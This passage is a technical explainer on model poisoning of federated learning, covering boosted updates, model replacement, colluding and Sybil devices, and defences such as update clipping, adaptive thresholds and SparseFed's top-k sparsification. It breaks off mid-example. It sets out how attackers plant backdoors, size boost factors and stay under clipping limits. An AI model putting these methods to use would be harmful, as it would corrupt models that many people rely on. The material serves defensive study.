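# Top-k update sparsification and per-device clipping against model poisoning in federated learning

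## Federated learning and how a compromised device poisons it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many devices or institutions. A central server sends out the current model, and each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes. Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term in 2016 with mobile phones in mind. A keyboard app, for example, could learn to predict words without anyone collecting what people type.

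Federated learning improves privacy but makes security harder. The server cannot see the data behind a participant's changes, so it has no direct way to tell whether the participant trained honestly or made up the numbers. An attacker who takes over a phone, for example through malware, can use it to alter a model that millions of other people rely on, an attack called model poisoning.

Models trained with federated learning are in everyday use. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists next-word prediction, emoji suggestion, text selection and reply suggestions on Google's Android, and speech recognition for Siri and the QuickType keyboard at Apple. It also mentions hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes three US nuclear-security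 laboratories that train language models on proprietary data they cannot share.

In Google's newest system, built by Daly and colleagues, phones instead upload encrypted training data, and sealed hardware on the server does the training. A compromised phone can still falsify its data, but it no longer computes its own update. The attacks below therefore concern the original design, in which participants do the training and send their updates. The nuclear-security laboratories use that design.

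### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Write $\theta_t$ for the list at the start of round $t$. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey with several dozen contributors, set out the usual sequence:

1. The server selects $n$ devices. Phones typically qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so that training does not slow the phone or drain its battery.
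2. Each selected device downloads $\theta_t$.
3. Each device trains its copy on its own data, usually in several small steps that each nudge the parameters towards a lower error. The difference between the parameters after training and before it is the device's update, $u_i$.
4. The server averages the updates it has received. This average is the aggregate.
5. The server adds the aggregate to the model, and the next round begins.

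In symbols,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

Many real systems give more weight to devices with more data, and many multiply the aggregate by a server learning rate, which sets how far the model moves each round. But the core is still a plain average, which doesn't limit any one device's influence, so a device that doubles its update doubles its effect on the model.

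### Phones and institutions

Avent and colleagues separate two settings. In the cross-device setting the participants are phones or other consumer gadgets, anywhere from a million to ten billion of them, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for a round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. In the cross-silo setting the participants are organisations, typically between 2 and 100, which are nearly always online and which the server knows by name. ("Device" covers both here. Many papers write "client".)

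Production rounds have since grown a little past the 2019 figures. Daly and colleagues report that a Japanese keyboard model on Google's older system was trained over 38 days in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point in that period, and 8.5 million contributed, each a little over twice on average. A defence that relies on a record of each phone's past behaviour would therefore have almost no data to use.

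An attacker's influence differs greatly between the two settings. A compromised phone among millions may be selected once or never, while a compromised hospital in a group of ten takes part in every round and contributes a tenth of the average. The hospital is also far easier to identify and expel, however.

### Why honest updates look unlike each other

Data is IID ("independent and identically distributed") when every sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Data on people's phones is non-IID because each device $i$ has its own distribution $P_i(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and correct labels $y$. The mix of labels may differ, since photographs of kangaroos come mostly from Australia. The inputs may differ under the same label, as when two people write the same word with different strokes. The correct label for the same input may also differ, because the most likely next word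 in a sentence varies from region to region. Some people also have far more data than others.

This carries over to the updates. *SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on the photographs on people's phones to tell cats from dogs. A cat owner's phone and a dog owner's phone pull the parameters in different directions, even though neither phone is compromised. Their updates can be very far apart in Euclidean distance (straight-line distance, extended to millions of dimensions), and the distance grows the more each phone trains before sending its update.

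Discarding unusual updates therefore has two flaws as a defence. It would exclude updates from people with unusual data, whose contribution is much of the reason for training on phones, and it would miss an attacker whose update is no more unusual than theirs.

### What an attacker can change, and to what end

An attacker can corrupt the model from a device in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples, for instance by relabelling pictures, but leaves the training software alone. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the software and can send the server any list of numbers as an update. Model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, because bad data does its damage through the update the device sends. The reverse probably does not hold, although Avent and colleagues knew of no formal proof.

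*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which introduced model poisoning as a class of attack, trained a word predictor on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, each standing in for one phone. With model poisoning, eight compromised users were enough to make the model produce the attacker's word half the time. Data poisoning needed 400 users to do as well according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5 per cent of users, or about 2,000, according to its results section. On either figure, model poisoning needed at least fifty times fewer devices.

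Attackers also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy or keep training from converging. The extreme form is the Byzantine attack, named after the distributed computing term for a faulty participant that may send anything. Operators have a fair chance of noticing an untargeted attack because the model visibly stops working.

A targeted attack leaves the model working but changes its answers on a few inputs that the attacker chooses. It is called a backdoor if the planted behaviour stays hidden on all other inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a word predictor finish particular sentences with a particular brand name. They called these semantic backdoors because the trigger is something in the scene or sentence. Earlier work relied on a special pattern of pixels that the attacker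 had to add to each image. A semantic backdoor works on unmodified inputs, so it can be triggered in every copy of the model without further effort from the attacker.

Some attacks are hard to classify as targeted or untargeted, such as one that spares only a small group of users. Targeted attacks are harder to defend against because the server does not know which inputs to check.

### Boosting and model replacement

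Suppose an attacker controls one device in a round of 100 and uses it to train a model $\theta^*$ that behaves normally except for the backdoor. If the attacker sends the plain difference $\theta^* - \theta_t$, the server divides it by 100 when averaging the updates, and later rounds of honest training soon erase the small change that remains.

The remedy, from the attacker's side, is to multiply by 100 before sending. This is boosting. With $u_1 = n(\theta^* - \theta_t)$ as the attacker's update, the averaging rule gives

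$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (\theta^* - \theta_t) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i = \theta^* + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i .$$

The old model cancels out, leaving the attacker's model plus the contributions of the 99 honest devices. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore called the attack "model replacement."

In a made-up example, a parameter stands at 0.50, the attacker wants it at 0.80, and the honest devices would raise it by 0.001 on average. Without boosting, the attacker sends 0.30 and the parameter moves to about 0.504. With boosting, the attacker sends 30 and the parameter moves to about 0.801, with the honest devices contributing only about 0.001 of the change.

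Honest updates would matter more early in training. If their average change were 0.1, the same boosted update would overshoot to about 0.90, and across millions of parameters such errors can spoil the model the attacker is trying to plant. Late in training, honest updates are smaller because the model already fits most people's data, and they largely cancel because they point in different directions. The attack therefore works best when the model is nearly finished. An operator who keeps updating the model after release is still exposed, because the attacker can wait until then to strike.

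The exact factor depends on the server's rule. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write it for the case where devices with more data get more weight:

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_k n_k}{\eta\, n_1},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples on device $k$, the sum runs over the devices in the round, device 1 is the attacker's and $\eta$ is the server learning rate. With equal amounts of data and $\eta = 1$ this is just the number of devices in the round. An attacker who does not know the factor can raise it a little each time it takes part and watch whether the backdoor takes hold. A factor that is too small still replaces part of the model.

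In the 2018 experiments, a single boosted update sent in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to nearly 100 per cent without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Honest training then gradually weakened the backdoor, but even one of the weaker word-prediction backdoors stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Data poisoning in a single round did not create a backdoor.

These results somewhat overstate the attack's strength. Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged the image data so that only the attacker held pictures with the trigger, and they measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs. The following year, Sun and colleagues ran a harder test. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s, and let honest devices hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s. With no defence, the attack weakened once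 fewer than 1 per cent of devices were compromised. A single device can therefore corrupt the model for a while, but keeping it corrupted when honest devices hold correctly labelled examples generally takes more than one.

### Colluding devices

Compromised devices that coordinate are called colluding devices. They may belong to many victims of the same malware, or one attacker may register many fake participants, which is known as a Sybil attack (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*).

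Collusion helps attackers in two ways. Devices in the same round can split a boosted update between them, so that each update stands out less. In a round of 100 devices, two attackers each need a boost factor of only 50, and ten attackers each need a factor of 10. Alternatively, they can all send the same update, as the attackers in Panda and colleagues' experiments do. These updates are at distance zero from one another, while honest non-IID updates are scattered around them. A filter that removes updates far from their neighbours may well keep the attackers and drop the honest devices.

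Panda and colleagues mostly assume that 2 per cent of devices are compromised and that 100 devices take part in each round. A round then contains two colluding attackers on average, and only about 13 per cent of rounds contain none. In a population of ten million phones, 2 per cent would be 200,000 compromised phones. Infecting that many with malware would be hard, but an attacker who can register fake devices cheaply could reach that number more easily.

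### Measuring an attack

Two numbers measure the outcome of a targeted attack. Attack accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Test accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs the model gets right. The attacker wants both to be high, since a backdoor in a broken model is useless. A defender wants low attack accuracy without giving up test accuracy, and has to report both because a server could keep out every backdoor by ignoring all updates, but its model would then learn nothing. An untargeted attack has no chosen inputs, so test accuracy alone measures its effect.

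Attack accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to make a classifier call every image with a certain pixel pattern a bird, the data-poisoning version of the attack scored 10 per cent. A tenth of the images were birds, so a classifier that labelled every image correctly would have scored the same. In word prediction, the best ordinary accuracy was around 20 per cent, so an attack accuracy of 50 per cent means the model completed the attacker's sentence more reliably than it predicted words in ordinary text.

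Boosting works because plain averaging limits neither the size of a device's update nor which parameters it can change. Clipping limits the size by scaling down any update longer than a set threshold, and top-k sparsification limits which parameters change to the k with the largest combined update. Panda and colleagues combined the two methods in SparseFed in 2021.

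## Clipping each device's update and choosing the threshold

To clip updates, the server sets a threshold $L$ and, before averaging, replaces each update $u_i$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}_L(u_i) = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{L}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right),$$

where $\lVert u_i \rVert$ is the update's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An update no longer than $L$ passes through unchanged. A longer one shrinks to length $L$, and because every entry shrinks by the same factor, its direction stays the same. With $L = 5$, an update of length 4 keeps its length, while an update of length 50 loses nine tenths of every entry. Boosting therefore gains an attacker nothing beyond the threshold.

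### How far compromised devices can move the average

Suppose $a$ of the $n$ devices in a round are compromised, and call that group $A$. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the attackers' part of the aggregate satisfies

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A} \mathrm{clip}_L(u_i) \right\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in A} \lVert \mathrm{clip}_L(u_i) \rVert \;\le\; \frac{aL}{n}.$$

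Two attackers among 100 devices with $L = 5$ can move the average by at most 0.1. They reach that limit only if their updates point in the same direction, as when colluding devices send the same update. Panda and colleagues write the limit as $\rho = pL$, where $p$ is the compromised share of devices.

That share is an average. If 2 per cent of a large population is compromised, about one round in 20 includes five or more attackers among its 100 devices, and they can move the average by 0.25 or more. The limit also applies only to a single round, so attackers who push in the same direction for 1,000 rounds, at 0.1 a round, could in principle move the model by 100. Honest devices' updates counteract this movement, and only experiments can show which effect is larger at a given threshold.

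### What to clip, and who should do it

Clipping came into federated learning largely as a privacy tool, and privacy researchers clip at different points depending on what they want to hide. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hiding a single training example from hiding a whole device's participation. To hide a single example, a device clips the gradients it computes while training, which limits how much any example can contribute. To hide a device's participation, the system clips the finished update.

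Clipping helps against model poisoning only when it is applied to the finished update. Per-example clipping happens inside the device's own software, which the attacker controls. Even a device that applied it correctly could build up a large update over many examples and training steps.

It also matters that the system clips the update rather than the trained model. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any fixed threshold there is a simple problem on which clipping the models prevents training from reaching the best solution. In their example, the best solution is longer than the threshold, and an average of clipped models can't exceed that length. Clipping updates avoids this problem because many clipped updates can add up to a model longer than the threshold.

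The server has to enforce the limit, because a compromised device can skip clipping its own update. The pseudocode for SparseFed lists clipping among the device's tasks, but in the appendix Panda and colleagues have the server enforce it. A server that sees individual updates can measure and shorten each one itself. If secure aggregation hides them, each device needs to prove cryptographically that its update is within the limit.

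A server could discard overlong updates instead of clipping them. Sun and colleagues treat the two policies as equivalent because they assume an attacker who knows the threshold and never exceeds it. The policies differ for honest devices, since clipping only reduces the influence of a person whose data produces a long update, while discarding removes it entirely.

### Two tests of the threshold

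The handwriting experiments by Sun and colleagues show the threshold's effect unusually clearly. In each round the server picked 30 of 3,383 devices, each holding about 100 digits from one writer, and each picked device made five passes over its data. In the tests of the threshold, one attacker took part in every round. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had a length below 2.

A threshold of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on test accuracy, but thresholds of 5 and 10 did not stop it. By the formula above, a single attacker among 30 can move the average by 0.1 at a threshold of 3, 0.17 at 5 and 0.33 at 10. At a threshold of 3, the attacker evidently could not find a working backdoor within a distance of 0.1 from the current model.

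The result is encouraging because a threshold of 3 leaves almost every honest update unchanged. But the margin is narrow, and it depended on the task. At a threshold of 10, the attack became harder as the number of targeted writers increased from 10 to 50.

Panda and colleagues ran a similar sweep on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated 10,000 devices, each holding five images from a single class. They compromised 100 devices and drew 100 of the 10,000 each round, so a round contained one attacker on average. The attackers tried to make the model mislabel 500 chosen images.

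| Clipping threshold | Attack accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 69.1% |

They measured both columns during the attack, so the attack probably lowered the test accuracy at threshold 10. That would explain why accuracy peaks at the middle setting. In their main comparison, the model reached 90 per cent with neither attackers nor clipping. Clipping alone lowered that to 88 per cent, although according to the appendix a threshold of 5 does not reduce accuracy and a threshold of 3 reduces it by more than 5 points. They used 5 for most experiments, but colluding devices later defeated that setting completely.

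The two sets of thresholds are not comparable, because an update's length depends on the number of parameters, the learning rate and how long each device trains. A threshold that works for a small digit classifier is little help in choosing one for a photograph classifier with seven million parameters. An operator has to measure honest updates on the model in question.

### Adding noise after clipping

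Clipping at a threshold of 5 failed on its own, but it weakened the attack without hurting test accuracy much once Sun and colleagues also added noise, a small random number drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, to every parameter. The idea comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would look almost the same whether or not any one participant had contributed, which would also prevent any one device from planting a backdoor. They added much less noise than this guarantee normally requires. They give 0.025 as the noise's variance in the text but as its standard deviation in a figure, which would make the noise about six times smaller.

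Noise reduced accuracy far more in Panda and colleagues' tests. With no attackers present, noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 lowered test accuracy from 90 to 70.5 per cent. In another experiment, noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. They add that this amount of noise is far too small to provide any differential privacy, and they left noise out of SparseFed.

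The size of the model may explain much of the disagreement. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With seven million parameters and $\sigma = 0.025$, the noise in a single round has a length of about 66, while the average of updates clipped at 5 can't be longer than 5. The noise partly cancels over many rounds because its direction is random each time.

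This is consistent with the theory, in which the error that Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise grows in proportion to $d$. Their experiments only partly follow this pattern. On CIFAR-10, noise lowered accuracy by 5.2 points for a network with 11.1 million parameters and by 0.9 points for one with 616,000, but it did not lower accuracy for one with 3.3 million.

For an operator who wants differential privacy, noise also complicates the choice of threshold. *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (2021) explains that the variance of the noise must grow with the square of the threshold. A high threshold therefore requires more noise, but a low one distorts the average of the honest updates.

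### How clipping distorts the honest average

Suppose a model has a single parameter and four honest devices. Three of them want to raise the parameter by 1 and the fourth, whose data is unusual, wants to lower it by 3. The mean is

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 3}{4} = 0,$$

so the model should stay where it is. With $L = 1$ the fourth device's update shrinks to $-1$, and the mean becomes

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 1 - 1}{4} = 0.5.$$

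The model now moves towards the majority. The fourth device's update still counts, but its size no longer reflects how badly the model fits that device's data. This systematic error, called clipping bias, arises even without an attacker, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help.

Zhang and colleagues follow such a bias through to the end of training. Their example has three devices and one parameter $x$, and the devices want to minimise

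$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-4)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(2x-1)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(6x+1)^2.$$

The three gradients add up to $41x$, so the total loss is smallest at $x = 0$. If each device takes one training step per round and the server clips at 1, training settles at $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$ instead. The gradients there are $-3.5$, $0$ and $24$. Clipping turns them into $-1$, $0$ and $1$, which cancel even though the third gradient is much larger in magnitude than the first.

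Clipping can also improve the result. If the same three devices train to completion before each upload, plain averaging settles at $\tfrac{13}{9}$, because each device reaches its own optimum and the average of those optima is not the best compromise. With clipping at 1, training settles at $\tfrac{2}{3}$, which is closer to the best compromise.

On real models, the damage from clipping depends on how much the lengths of honest updates differ. If they are all equally long, clipping shortens them by the same factor, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate. If a few are much longer than the rest, clipping reduces their influence relative to the others. In Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof, the error from differences between devices remains even if every device computes its exact gradient from all its data.

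The experiments used a strict threshold, half the average length of an update. On handwritten digits, AlexNet, an older image network, lost 0.2 points of accuracy when every device had a similar mix of digits and 3.6 points when two digits made up most of each device's data. ResNet-18, a more modern design, lost only 0.1 points on the same skewed data, and its updates were much closer in length. The choice of network can therefore matter as much as the skew in the data.

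### Why a fixed threshold loosens during training

A clipping threshold that fits honest updates in the middle of training is far too high by the end. Honest devices multiply their gradients by a learning rate before sending them, and most training schedules lower that rate towards zero. The gradients also shrink as the model improves. A compromised device has no reason to shrink its updates, so it can keep sending ones as large as the threshold allows.

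If two of 100 devices are attackers, $L = 5$, and honest updates have shrunk to a length of 0.02, the 98 honest devices together can move the average by at most 0.0196, even if their updates all point in the same direction. The attackers can still move it by 0.1, about five times as much. Each of their updates is 250 times as long as an honest one, in line with Panda and colleagues' remark that an attacker's update can be hundreds of times larger than the rest. Model replacement becomes possible again, at the stage of training where it works best. The same weakness appears at the start of training if the learning rate begins low and rises gradually.

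Panda and colleagues confirmed part of this by having devices send raw gradients and the server apply the learning rate. Attack accuracy against clipping fell from 100 to 66 per cent. They call this setup unrealistic because devices can take only one training step per upload, which requires far more communication. Small adjustments to the attack also restored its accuracy to 100 per cent.

### Thresholds that follow the updates

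The simplest remedy is to scale the threshold with the learning rate $\lambda(t)$, so that round $t$ uses $L \cdot \lambda(t)$. Panda and colleagues tried this alongside two older defences, trimmed mean and Bulyan, which discard extreme values or outlying updates. Attack accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 81.4 per cent with trimmed mean and 81.8 per cent with Bulyan. The scaled threshold accounts for changes in the learning rate but not for gradients that shrink because the model has improved.

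Another option is to use the median length of the current round's updates as the threshold. FLAME, which Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine in *Hammer and Anvil*, does this after filtering out updates with suspicious directions, and then adds noise. The median needs no tuning and shrinks along with the honest updates. A few attackers can shift it only slightly. If 10 of 100 devices send enormous updates, the threshold rises from the median of the honest lengths to about their 56th percentile. However, the server shortens nearly half of all updates in every round, which can cause clipping bias.

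In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) found that FLAME did far better than clipping alone. They trained only a short list of numbers added to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and compromised a quarter of the devices. Clipping alone reduced attack accuracy from 41.7 to 22.0 per cent on pictures of flowers and from 93.9 to 86.2 per cent on aircraft, but attack accuracy rose from 16.3 to 22.5 per cent on pets and from 34.8 to 37.5 per cent on textures. With FLAME, it was between 3.8 and 16.4 per cent on all four. The attackers poisoned their training data but did not boost their updates, so there was probably little excess length for clipping to remove. FLAME's advantage may therefore owe more to its filter and noise than to its median threshold.

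A more careful rule comes from Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*. Their Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC) starts from $f$, the largest number of attackers that the operator wants to tolerate in a round. The server sorts the updates by length, computes

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f(n-f)}{n} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down, and shortens the $k$ longest updates to the length of the next longest. With 100 devices and $f = 10$, it shortens the 18 longest to the length of the 19th. As long as attackers are a minority, $k$ is at least $f$, so at least one of the $k+1$ longest updates is honest. The threshold can therefore never exceed the length of the longest honest update. As $f$ approaches half of the devices, the rule approaches clipping at the median.

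Allouah and colleagues also prove that clipping with a fixed threshold fails to meet a standard definition of robustness, which lets the server's result differ from the average of the honest updates only in proportion to how much those updates differ from one another. For example, if every device sends the same update, of length $2L$, the result should equal that update, but clipping with a threshold of $L$ halves it. ARC would leave the updates unchanged because its threshold would equal their common length. They prove that ARC preserves the robustness of any aggregation rule that follows it, up to a factor of three.

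The CIFAR-10 experiments had one attacker among 17 devices and combined ARC with four robust aggregation rules, which replace the average with something harder to distort, such as the median of each parameter. Each rule's score was its lowest accuracy across five untargeted attacks. With moderately skewed data, the rules scored between 41 and 52 per cent without clipping and between 67 and 69 per cent with ARC. With heavily skewed data, ARC raised the scores from between 14 and 41 per cent to between 60 and 63 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary training with no attacker. On handwritten digits, a fixed threshold of 2 protected the model when attackers reversed their gradients but not when they trained on wrong labels, while ARC protected it in both cases.

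These large gains are only indirect evidence for SparseFed, because it uses a plain average and mainly addresses backdoors. ARC's advantage also disappeared when Allouah and colleagues started training from badly chosen parameters.

Setting $f$ to 2 because 2 per cent of devices are compromised would be a mistake in rounds of 100 devices. The server would then shorten only the three longest updates, but about one round in seven contains four or more attackers. If four attackers send equally enormous updates, the threshold equals the length of those updates and nothing gets clipped. With $f = 10$, it would take 19 attackers in one round to prevent clipping this way. A fixed upper limit on update length, in addition to the adaptive threshold, would be a simple safeguard.

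Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, use a harsher rule that shortens every update above the median length to the length of the shortest update in the round. They argue that an attacker clipped only to the median would still outweigh many honest devices. They apply the rule after a filtering step that may let some attackers through, and report that it especially helps FoolsGold, one of the weaker filters. But an honest device just above the median ends up with less influence than one just below it. It also seems that a compromised device could nearly erase every update above the median by sending an update of almost zero length.

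A made-up example shows how the rules differ. In one round, six honest devices send updates of length 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and an attacker sends one of length 40. Late in training, the learning rate has fallen tenfold and the honest updates have shrunk with it, but the attacker still sends an update of length 40.

| Rule | Attacker's length after clipping, early | Attacker's length after clipping, late | Longest honest update, early |
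|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 5 | stays at 4 |
| 5, scaled with the learning rate | 5 | 0.5 | stays at 4 |
| Median | 3 | 0.3 | falls to 3 |
| ARC with $f = 1$ | 4 | 0.4 | stays at 4 |
| Above the median, cut to the shortest | 1 | 0.1 | falls to 1 |

Only the fixed threshold lets the attacker dominate late in training. Scaling the threshold with the learning rate is the easiest improvement, since it requires nothing from the devices. The last three rules require the length of every update, which secure aggregation hides.

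### Attackers who stay within the threshold

No threshold excludes an attacker who keeps updates within the permitted length. The threshold is hard to keep secret, especially if the software on every phone contains it, and secrecy would not help much. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can send an overlong update, and clipping will shorten it to exactly the permitted length without changing its direction.

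A well-prepared attacker does better by looking for a backdoored model close enough to the current one that the boosted difference fits under the threshold. Sun and colleagues tested against such an attacker, which makes the success of their threshold of 3 more convincing. They warn that stronger attacks may exist under such a limit, particularly for someone who can plan across many rounds.

Later work by Fenaux and colleagues supports this warning. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 devices, one of them compromised and sending updates exactly at the clipping threshold. With clipping, attack accuracy was 90.5 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent without a defence, and test accuracy was 87.9 per cent. With eight compromised devices, attack accuracy was almost 100 per cent. They found that one compromised device was enough for the attack to succeed at any threshold loose enough for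 the model to learn properly. FLAME was slightly more resistant, with two compromised devices reaching 55.6 per cent attack accuracy.

Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every honest update before sending its own, which no real attacker is likely to manage. That advantage helps in evading filters such as FLAME's, but matters much less against clipping, where the attacker only needs to stay within the threshold. A more important difference from the handwriting experiment may be the attacker's share of each round, which is 5 per cent instead of 3.3. A single hospital in a group of 20 would have the same 5 per cent share.

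Clipping also lets the attacker choose how to distribute the permitted length across parameters. In a model with seven million parameters, an update of length 5 can change every parameter by about 0.002, or a single parameter by 5.

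## Applying only the largest coordinates of the aggregate

Top-k sparsification limits the attacker's choice of parameters. After averaging the clipped updates, the server changes only the k parameters with the largest entries in that round. An attacker can still submit changes to any parameter, but they affect the model only if that parameter's entry in the average is among the k largest.

The technique began as a way to save bandwidth when many computers train one model together. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) found that 99.9 per cent of the gradient data they exchange is redundant. By sending only the largest entries and storing the rest for later, they cut each exchange for one image classifier from 97 megabytes to 0.35 without losing accuracy. Panda and colleagues believe they were the first to propose sparsifying the aggregate as a defence. In their method,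 SparseFed, the server selects the largest entries, so devices still upload their full updates.

Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018), in *Sparsified SGD with Memory*, give the formal definition. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\mathrm{top}_k(x)_j = \begin{cases} x_j & \text{if } |x_j| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only absolute size counts, so with $k = 2$ the vector $(0.3, -0.7, 0.1, 0.5)$ becomes $(0, -0.7, 0, 0.5)$.

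### One round of SparseFed

The server keeps two vectors from round to round, each with one entry per parameter and each starting at zero. The momentum $v_t$ is a running total of recent aggregates in which older ones count for less. The error memory $e_t$ stores whatever the server has not yet applied to the model. In round $t$:

1. The server clips each of the $n$ updates to length $L$.
2. It averages them into the aggregate, $\bar u_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{clip}_L(u_i)$.
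3. It multiplies the old momentum by a factor $\mu$, typically 0.9, and adds the aggregate: $v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + \bar u_t$.
4. It adds the momentum to the error memory: $w_t = e_{t-1} + v_t$.
5. It takes the k largest entries: $\Delta_t = \mathrm{top}_k(w_t)$.
6. It clears those entries from the memory, $e_t = w_t - \Delta_t$, and sets the momentum to zero at the same k positions.
7. It changes the model, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\Delta_t$, where $\eta$ is the server learning rate.

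These steps reconcile two conflicting listings of the algorithm by Panda and colleagues. In the main listing, the server computes the momentum but adds the plain aggregate to the memory, so the momentum never affects the model. In the appendix listing, the server adds the momentum to the memory, as in step 4, but no line clears the memory. Panda and colleagues confirm in the text next to that listing that they cleared it in practice.

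The clearing line in the main listing subtracts $\Delta_t$ from the momentum instead of setting the corresponding entries to zero. The two operations give the same result for the memory, because $\Delta_t$ is exactly what the memory held at those positions, but not for the momentum. If a parameter had a momentum of 0.3 and a stored entry of 1.0, subtraction would leave a momentum of −0.7, and the server would start moving the parameter in the opposite direction.

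Both listings also have inconsistent signs. The devices send their trained parameters minus the original ones, which points towards lower error, and the server then subtracts the result, which would undo the training. Subtraction would be right if the devices sent raw gradients, which point towards higher error. *FetchSGD* (Rothchild, Panda and colleagues, 2020), an earlier method for saving bandwidth, subtracts gradients, so its signs are consistent. Its steps come in the same order as the ones above.

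### Why the server keeps what it leaves out

Stich and colleagues point out that a server that discarded the smaller entries might never change some parameters. Such a parameter would keep its initial value even if every device sent a small increase for it each round. With error feedback, the small entries add up in the memory until they are large enough for the server to apply them.

When devices do their own sparsifying, each needs its own memory of what it left out. Rothchild and colleagues explain that this fails on phones because a phone may take part only once, and then what it has stored never reaches the model. In SparseFed the server does the sparsifying, so it can keep a single memory for all devices without knowing which device contributed what.

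Error feedback delays updates, but they still reach the model. In the analysis by Stich and colleagues, the gap between the actual model and one that received every update in full equals the content of the memory. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) describes the method as ordinary training with a delay. This works well for training with honest devices because gradients change slowly from one step to the next, so a late update still points in roughly the right direction.

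The delay can be long, and the method sets no limit on it for any single parameter. When Lin and colleagues sent 0.1 per cent of the entries at each step, most parameters changed only once every 600 to 1,000 steps. Panda and colleagues trained a model of about 6.6 million parameters for 2,400 rounds. At one of their settings, $k = 5{,}000$, the server makes 12 million changes over the run, fewer than two per parameter on average.

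They also prove a limit on the total size of the memory, measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If top-k leaves out at most a fraction $\omega$ of that sum each round, the memory never exceeds

$$L\sqrt{d}\cdot\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

The factor $L\sqrt{d}$ is the largest possible sum of one round's clipped average. If the server leaves out 90 per cent each round, the memory can hold up to nine times that sum. The proof does not include momentum, which could raise the limit tenfold with $\mu = 0.9$. The limit also applies to the total across all parameters, so it does little to restrict how much an attacker can store on a few of them.

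The stage at which the learning rate is applied also matters. In step 7, the server applies it when releasing an entry from the memory, so an entry stored earlier in training, when the rate was higher, moves the model only at the current, lower rate. In federated learning, however, devices usually multiply their updates by the learning rate before sending them, so the entries are already scaled when they enter the memory. Near the end of training, new honest entries are then tiny, and older ones, including an attacker's, are more likely to rank among the k largest.

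### A three-round example

Take a model with six parameters and five devices, with $L = 1$, $k = 2$, a server learning rate of 1 and no momentum. In every round the four honest devices each send

$$(0.6,\; 0.55,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0.1,\; 0),$$

and the attacker sends

$$(0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 10,\; 0,\; 0).$$

Without clipping, the attacker's entry averages $10/5 = 2.0$. The honest devices' two main entries average 0.48 and 0.44, so the attacker's parameter enters the top k immediately and moves by 2.0.

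Clipping shrinks the attacker's update to length 1, and its entry averages to 0.2. The honest updates have length 0.82, so clipping leaves them unchanged. The table shows the memory in each round just before the server selects the largest coordinates.

| Round | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 (attacker's) | Parameter 5 | Parameter 6 | Server changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
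| 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 4 and 1 |

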